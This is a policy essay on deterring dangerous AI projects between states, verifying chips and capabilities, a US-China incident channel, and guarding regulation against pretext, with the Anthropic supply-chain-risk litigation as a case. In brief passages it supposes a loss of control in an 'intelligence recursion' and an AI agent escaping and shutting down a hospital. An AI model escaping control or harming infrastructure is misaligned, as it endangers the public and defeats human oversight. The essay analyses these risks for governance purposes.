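In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

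Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Rivals have a reason to stop such a project because it would endanger every country if the state running it lost control, and may give that state weapons they can't counter if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals also have the means to stop it, because AI companies are easy to spy on and data centres are easy to damage. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. A government that understood this would expect its project to be stopped before it was finished.

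The proposed escalation ladder begins with espionage on developers' messages, devices and buildings, whereas a domestic regulator starts by asking the company a question. Covert sabotage comes next, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The state's first open step would be a cyberattack on data centres or their power plants. Physical strikes on the same targets follow, though the three writers consider them probably unnecessary. The last step is large-scale attacks or threats against things unrelated to AI.

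Hendrycks and colleagues want all sides to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also think the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. A country that allows inspections can show that a data centre only serves customers, and so protect it from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missiles.

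### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states will respond if a rival develops AI without limits, but argues that MAIM fails several of the seven conditions for successful deterrence. The last column applies the same conditions to a narrower demand, that Calder's government disclose what Heron can do.

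| Condition | MAIM | A demand for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | A recursion could grow quickly out of permitted work, such as automated programming | Calder's government could answer every question about Heron and hide another model |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Progress is gradual and hard to see from abroad | A missed deadline is obvious, but a false answer isn't |
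| The deterrer can communicate the line | "Destabilizing" projects have no exact definition | "Send these test results by 1 March" is clear |
| The deterrer has the capability to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it | Delay may be enough, if it costs more than disclosure |
| The deterrer has the will to act | Open attacks could start a wider war | Few governments would risk a war over a missing report |
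| The threat outweighs the gain | The prize may be world dominance | Secrecy is usually worth less than dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear of losing could make leaders either cautious or reckless | The same, and Calder may be hiding results from its own government |

MIRI thinks the main problem is the lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor. AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model trained to be better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and new tools can improve a model after training. A foreign government has to rely on spies to judge all this. Its rival can also approach the line in small steps. If Heron designs 10% of Calder's experiments in January, 15% in February and 20% in March, Calder hasn't done anything in any single month that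 would obviously justify an attack.

MIRI points out that this makes the demand for inspections circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it can't obtain them by threatening to punish a crossing, because it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI. MIRI compares this to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and warns that information obtained this way would need the utmost scrutiny. Making the refusal itself the red line would partly solve the problem, because everyone can see a refusal. But Calder's government could then avoid punishment by sending a false report.

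The threat also has to be believable. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a saved version if someone sabotages one. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both continued more slowly, and sabotage did not stop AI development in any of the games. The games are a small sample, however, and are not evidence of what governments would do.

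Suppose a government values finishing first at $1 trillion, and sabotage has a 50% chance of causing a delay that would cost it $200 billion. The threat has an expected cost of $100 billion, a tenth of the prize, so the government carries on. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten much greater harm, which means escalating towards the attacks it is least willing to carry out.

Disclosure is a smaller concession. If keeping Heron's results secret is worth only $50 billion to Calder's government, the same threat is enough to make it disclose them. The threat is no longer enough if the government expects an honest answer to provoke an attack on the project, because secrecy is then worth as much as the project itself.

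### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one possible red line. In a post that MIRI quotes, he argues that such research, done by thousands of AIs, would probably take months, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that others think the process could plausibly be much faster, and that waiting for it to begin leaves almost no margin for error. Even with months to investigate, spies would still have to distinguish fully automated research from a company's use of many programming assistants.

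Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* had already argued against the alternatives to deterrence. It argued that leaving developers alone would let dangerous models spread. A voluntary pause would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. A national project to win the race outright would provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

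The comparison has some force, since MIRI also proposes a form of deterrence. MIRI also concedes that cautious leaders might abandon a project if they expected to lose a huge investment, even when the possible gain was larger. But a threat isn't credible just because the alternatives are weak. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue more convincingly that governments will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects than that this temptation will keep the peace.

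### Announcing thresholds in advance

Under multi-sovereign deterrence, several governments would each announce in advance the threshold at which they would intervene against an AI project. This would satisfy the condition that a deterrer communicate its red line. It would also make the threat more believable, because a leader who has publicly named a threshold will be embarrassed to ignore a violation. However, a leader could also act on poor evidence to avoid that embarrassment.

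A rival can use a published threshold to work out how far it can safely go. If governments promise to intervene when AI does all of a company's research, a company can let AI do 95% of it without triggering intervention. When governments choose different thresholds, the lowest one determines when there is a risk of attack, because a single state can carry one out.

More governments also means more chances of a mistake. Suppose five of them watch a harmless project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it has crossed the line. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is:

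1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If they agreed to act only when at least three of the five had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken intervention would fall to about 0.9%. In practice their errors wouldn't be independent, because allies share intelligence and could all rely on the same bad source. A frightened government might also refuse to wait for the others. It would be safer to announce thresholds for milder steps first, such as a request for an explanation or a joint test, and to leave sabotage out of the automatic response.

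### When disclosure calms a rival and when it invites an attack

Suppose a rival government would attack if it thought there was more than a 50% chance that Heron was running a recursion, and suppose a disclosure would show whether Heron was running one.

| Rival's belief before disclosure | Without disclosure | With full, believable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No attack | 30% chance that the truth provokes an attack |
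| 60% | Attack | 60% chance of an attack, 40% chance that the truth prevents it |

Disclosure therefore helps most when a rival is already alarmed enough to attack. Before that point, at least in this simple version, it can only make an attack more likely. Calder's government might still disclose early to keep suspicion from growing, or because it knows that Heron is harmless. But if only governments with harmless models volunteer information, rivals will treat silence as a bad sign, as buyers do when a seller stays silent.

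The details of a report matter as well as its conclusion. A full inspection report would show where Calder's chips are and how it powers and cools them, and Hendrycks and colleagues list cooling systems and power plants among the possible targets. A report that Heron is six months ahead could persuade a rival to strike before the lead grows. Officials could use even a harmless report to justify an attack by citing its admitted gaps as evidence of concealment, much as the American and British governments used omissions in Iraq's declaration. Calder's government would be safer disclosing the total number of chips than a map of their locations, and letting an agreed third party see the details.

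### Which facts can states check?

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which makes the chips fairly easy to track. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers obtain a licence identifying the chips and their buyer, and that inspectors compare declared stocks with what they find on site. Tamper-evident cameras could show that the chips are still in place, and inspectors could watch companies dispose of old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. That is probably true of a huge site with its own power plant, but less likely for chips spread among ordinary servers.

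Chips can also help to prove where they are. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of t seconds puts an upper limit on the distance, d:

d ≤ (300,000 km per second × t) ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

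In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test most of the technology.

None of these methods measures what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance, but a correlation across models of very different sizes doesn't help much in comparing two of similar size. Foreign inspectors would have to run Heron to learn whether it can attack water systems, and a successful test would also show them how to carry out such an attack.

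One proposal is to have an AI system inspect the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the developer is complying, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting model, and neither would want the other to train it. METR's difficulties with its AI assistants in the Hugging Face inquiry are another reason for caution.

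MIRI would move the red line back to chip manufacturing or to the concentration of chips in data centres, so that governments would not have to measure capability. Governments could check compliance much more easily, but the limits would also block harmless uses of the same chips, and MIRI accepts that some benefits of advanced AI would arrive later. For now, rival states could more realistically verify an agreement about chips than a statement about what Heron can do.

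### The American-Chinese incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two presidents nevertheless agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes this agreement as the most significant result of otherwise modest talks.

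Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos helped to revive the idea of a US-China emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Safety was only one motive. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support for talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

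After the American and Chinese presidents met at the White House in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom noted that the White House had not specified when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share.

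A channel could be valuable even if states disclosed no capabilities. If one of Calder's agents escaped and shut down a hospital in China, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could correct them. But a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence the other side could check, such as logs.

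In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the United States and China to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Officials would hear about break-ins that did little damage under Triolo's trigger, but might not be notified under Chan's until an incident had caused serious harm, such as a hospital closure.

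Triolo also points out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, and a report to California under SB 53 could reach Washington too late for a hotline to help. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

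The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest they have come to capability disclosure, but they would share methods rather than results. Calder's government could explain how it tests for cyberattacks without revealing that Heron had passed. Shared methods would still be useful, because later disclosures would be hard to compare if the two sides measured different things.

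On 16 November the United States tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

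Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, VOA reports. If he is right, a realistic next step would be a written list of incidents that both sides must report within a set number of hours. The list could start with break-ins by AI agents to the computer systems of hospitals, power companies and water utilities, since reporting these would not require either government to reveal how capable its best model is.

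## How can a regime be kept from serving as a pretext?

An agency that demands disclosure also gains a respectable reason to act against a company it already wanted to punish. If Calder honestly reports that Heron can attack water systems, a hostile official can restrict the company and cite public safety. Nobody can directly know the official's motive, but a law can make a pretextual decision harder to reach and easier to expose.

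### What counts as a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for action that is not the real one. Suppose the agency keeps Heron off the market for 90 days and cites the attack on the water system. One test is whether it would have done the same, on the same evidence, to a company that no official disliked. If not, the safety finding is a pretext even if it is true, just as Israel could have used a justified finding about Iran as a pretext.

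Other decisions can look like pretexts from outside. If the verifier tested Heron on a faulty copy of the utilities' software, the agency has made an honest mistake that a new test will correct. Officials who hold Heron for a year because they sincerely fear a 5% chance of danger are overcautious, and they need a limit on how long they can hold it rather than an investigation of their motives. A sound decision can also serve another interest. If Heron fails two independent tests, the restriction should stand even if the delay helps a rival with friends in government, but an official with ties to that rival shouldn't impose it.

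| Sign of a pretext | How it might look with Heron | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting reasons | Officials cite water systems in March and pathogens in April, after the first test proves faulty | They have new evidence |
| Unequal treatment | A rival's model gets the same score and goes on sale | The rival has better safeguards |
| Departures from procedure | The director announces the restriction before the verifier reports | An attack is under way |
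| No path to clearance | The order doesn't say what would end it | Nobody yet knows how to fix the danger |

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that one restriction in ten is a pretext, and that each sign appears in 60% of pretexts and 20% of honest decisions. If the signs are independent, one raises the chance of a pretext from 10% to 25%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. But the signs often occur together for innocent reasons. In a real emergency, officials skip steps and then have to correct their first explanation, so seeing both signs may tell us little more than seeing one. Haste is a weaker explanation for unequal treatment, or for an order that still has no path to clearance after several months.

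### The census case

The main American precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and his only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes the Court's finding that Commerce "went to great lengths to elicit the request" from that department or any other willing agency. Courthouse News reports that the trial judge had found that Ross was looking into the question long before the Justice Department showed any interest.

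The Court sent the decision back to Commerce by five votes to four. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, the justices considered the decision reasonable and supported by the evidence, but rejected it because Ross had contrived his reason. An agency can therefore lose in court over a decision it had the power to make if it hides its real reason.

Chief Justice John Roberts kept the rule narrow. He accepted as normal that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but he objected here because the sole stated reason seemed contrived. He added that courts should rarely review a record as extensive as this one. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes another justice, who thought that courts should not ask at all whether Ross had given his "real reasons". An official who disliked Calder but could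 also point to one genuine safety concern would probably win under this precedent.

Winning might not help Calder much either. In the 2019 census case, the justices left the government free to try again with a better explanation, but delay hurt the government because, as SCOTUSblog noted, it had said it needed to finalize the census form within days. With Heron, delay would instead hurt Calder, which would lose sales every week the restriction stayed in force while officials rewrote their reasons.

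### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the term by 5 p.m. on the 27th or he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.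 The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws.

The government's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract and has since joined the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms would give it a veto over operations, and that the company had grown hostile in the press. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic alleged that these reasons were a pretext for retaliation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, one for each law, and the courts reached opposite results.

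| Issue | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Acts by "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
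| Did officials properly rule out milder measures? | No, the record didn't discuss any | Yes, Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system |
| Could Anthropic's chance to respond come afterwards? | No, the government had shown no urgency | Yes, the government needed to act quickly |
| Did officials retaliate for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, they acted because of a contract dispute |
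| Result | Designation set aside | Designation still in force |

The California court relied on the census case and found most of the signs of a pretext. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted this claim, and the government then argued that Anthropic might send a "poisoned" update. By then, Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

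The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Its two-judge majority held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On retaliation, the majority noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety and removed it only when the contract talks failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because otherwise the government could designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

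The difference between the laws explains much of the split, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. But the courts disagree about why officials acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he made it over a contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. Yet the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance". A contract dispute also can't explain why he barred contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the government conceded had no statutory basis. Whatever his motive, that order went far beyond the risk he described.

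The D.C. Circuit's reading of "supply chain risk" makes a pretext harder to prove in future cases. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a supply chain risk. When a rule covers almost every supplier, officials decide whom to use it against, and a court has little basis for reviewing their choice. The FRONTIER Act's loose definition of "imminent" risk could cause the same problem for AI developers.

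For now, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests are unlikely to succeed, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve this one's chances.

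### Eight safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Cost | Effect on the agency's threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Officials choose a target and then invent a rule | Developers can aim just below the line | More believable, because developers know what to expect |
| Written reasons, dated before the order | Officials change their story later | Staff time, and a file that spies would like to read | More believable |
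| Separate fact-finder and decision-maker | An official orders the finding he wants | A few days' delay | More believable, because the finding is |
| Equal application | Officials single out a company they dislike | Tests of rival models as well | More believable |
| Time limit with a stated default | Officials restrict a model by doing nothing | A slow agency may have to let a dangerous model go | Weaker if the default is release |
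| Closed list of outcomes | Officials demand favours unrelated to safety | No ready response to an unforeseen danger | Slightly weaker |
| Appeal | Errors and bias go uncorrected | Legal delay, and more people who see secrets | Weaker if an appeal suspends the order |
| Reports to the legislature | A pattern of favouritism stays hidden | Leaks, and pressure from lawmakers with their own motives | More believable if reports also list cases where the agency did nothing |

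One of the worst features of the Pentagon case was that the official bargaining with the company also judged how dangerous it was. Separating the fact-finder from the decision-maker would have prevented this. For Heron, the verifier should sign and date its report before the director proposes a restriction. The verifier also needs a fixed term, because the separation fails if the director can replace a verifier who gives an unwelcome answer.

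Equal application is the hardest of these safeguards to check. Before restricting Heron for more than a brief period, the agency could run the same test on the two or three models closest to it in ability. If a rival's model also fails but stays on sale, officials should have to explain in writing why they treated the two differently. The extra testing would take testers away from other work, and it wouldn't help when Heron is the first model with the ability in question.

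### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments can reasonably review frontier models before release. Her standard is that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the review. She wrote the questions for the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, and the White House has said it will keep that framework secret.

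The order uses a classified benchmark to determine which models are covered. De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She notes that officials have for decades published the encryption strength at which export rules apply while keeping their assessment methods secret.

The order allows a review to last up to 30 days. De Mooy argues that the limited release of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. She wants the developer to be free to release the model once the period expires. Under her proposal, a review could end before then in only five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

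By August about 100 organizations had early access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable, so officials could use it to reward friends.

To give developers recourse against a wrong decision, De Mooy asks for a written explanation, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different government authority.

She wants the agency to publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what results, and to promptly announce any restriction. If the agency stopped reporting, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated lapses could end its authority unless Congress renewed it.

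Judging by what the government has made public, its framework leaves almost all of these questions unanswered. The FRONTIER Act does better on time limits and appeals, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days and the developer can demand a hearing.

De Mooy's default to release is the weakest part of her standard. She would let officials keep a model off the market under some other law, but in June they had to resort to export controls, which worked poorly against Fable 5. Making the default depend on the model's first test result would be safer.

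### The case for secrecy and speed

Some secrecy is necessary. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the government's approach but acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks officials can detect. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding model details and threat data could become targets. An attacker might learn how to use Heron from a full public account of why the agency restricted it.

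None of this requires officials to hide that a restriction exists, how long it will last or who imposed it. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could read the full file on Heron without publishing it.

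Emergencies are a harder objection. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply in wartime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that in September the court accepted that Anthropic could respond after the fact, partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Lost sales, unlike deaths in an attack, can be made up later, but that comparison would justify almost any order against a company during a war.

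The California court instead required the government to show why giving notice would do harm. For example, if officials warn a suspected terrorist group that they are about to freeze its money, the group can move the money first. The closest AI equivalent is a developer about to publish its model's weights, because a warning would let it publish them before the order arrived. Where notice would do no such harm, even one day's notice could expose a basic error, such as the belief that Anthropic could switch off a model the Pentagon had installed. The Pentagon also gave itself six months to remove Claude, so it probably had time to ask Anthropic first.

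Strict standards of proof can let dangerous models go on sale. If officials could act only after showing that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a model with a 32% chance of being dangerous after one positive test would still be sold.

### Acting first and justifying it later

A regime could let officials act at once in an emergency if their order expired quickly and someone reviewed it afterwards. Suppose the agency can hold Heron for 14 days on thin evidence, costing Calder $20 million. A hostile official could do that much damage before anyone checked. If the official could renew the order five times on the same evidence, the cost would reach $120 million, so each renewal has to require new evidence.

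Even one short order can be abused. An official could time it to coincide with a rival's launch, or offer to lift it early if Calder agreed to something unrelated to safety. The review should therefore go ahead even if the order has expired, and the reviewer should publish the result. The reviewer also has to be independent. Anthropic got a chance to respond after its designation, but its answers went to the department that had made the decision and changed nothing.

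Courts are too slow to prevent pretextual holds on their own. The California court provisionally blocked the designation within 17 days of Anthropic's lawsuit, which is fast for a court but longer than the emergency hold on Heron. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit didn't rule until almost seven months after the designation. The hold's expiry date would protect Calder, while the later review would mainly discourage officials from imposing a pretextual hold on the next developer.

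### An agency that never acts

An agency can also become so afraid of accusations that it stops using its powers. Suppose the fine for skipping a required test is $200 million, and honest testing would cost Calder $60 million on average. The fine deters Calder only if the chance of being fined is above 30%. If the agency has lost a lawsuit and now fines only one offender in ten, the expected fine is $20 million, and Calder skips the test.

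Inaction also makes later action look more suspect. If the agency ignores nine models that cross its threshold and then restricts Heron, Calder can point to the nine as evidence of unequal treatment, even if officials had only become more willing to act. Small, routine responses avoid this problem. An agency that automatically holds every model for two weeks after a positive test builds a record of treating companies alike, and developers learn that it will enforce its rules.

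The law can put similar pressure on officials who do nothing. When a model crosses a published threshold and the agency decides not to act, the agency should have to record its reasons and include the case in its report to the legislature. Officials who follow the procedure in good faith should not be personally liable if a restriction turns out to be mistaken, since otherwise they will prefer to wait.

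Advance notice, a high standard of proof and an appeal that suspends the order all protect Calder from a hostile official, but they also keep a dangerous model on the market longer. It is sensible to require stronger safeguards for longer restrictions. A two-week hold could take effect without notice and stay in force during an appeal. For a 90-day restriction, the agency would have to give notice first and meet a higher standard of proof, and a judge could suspend the order if the evidence looked weak.
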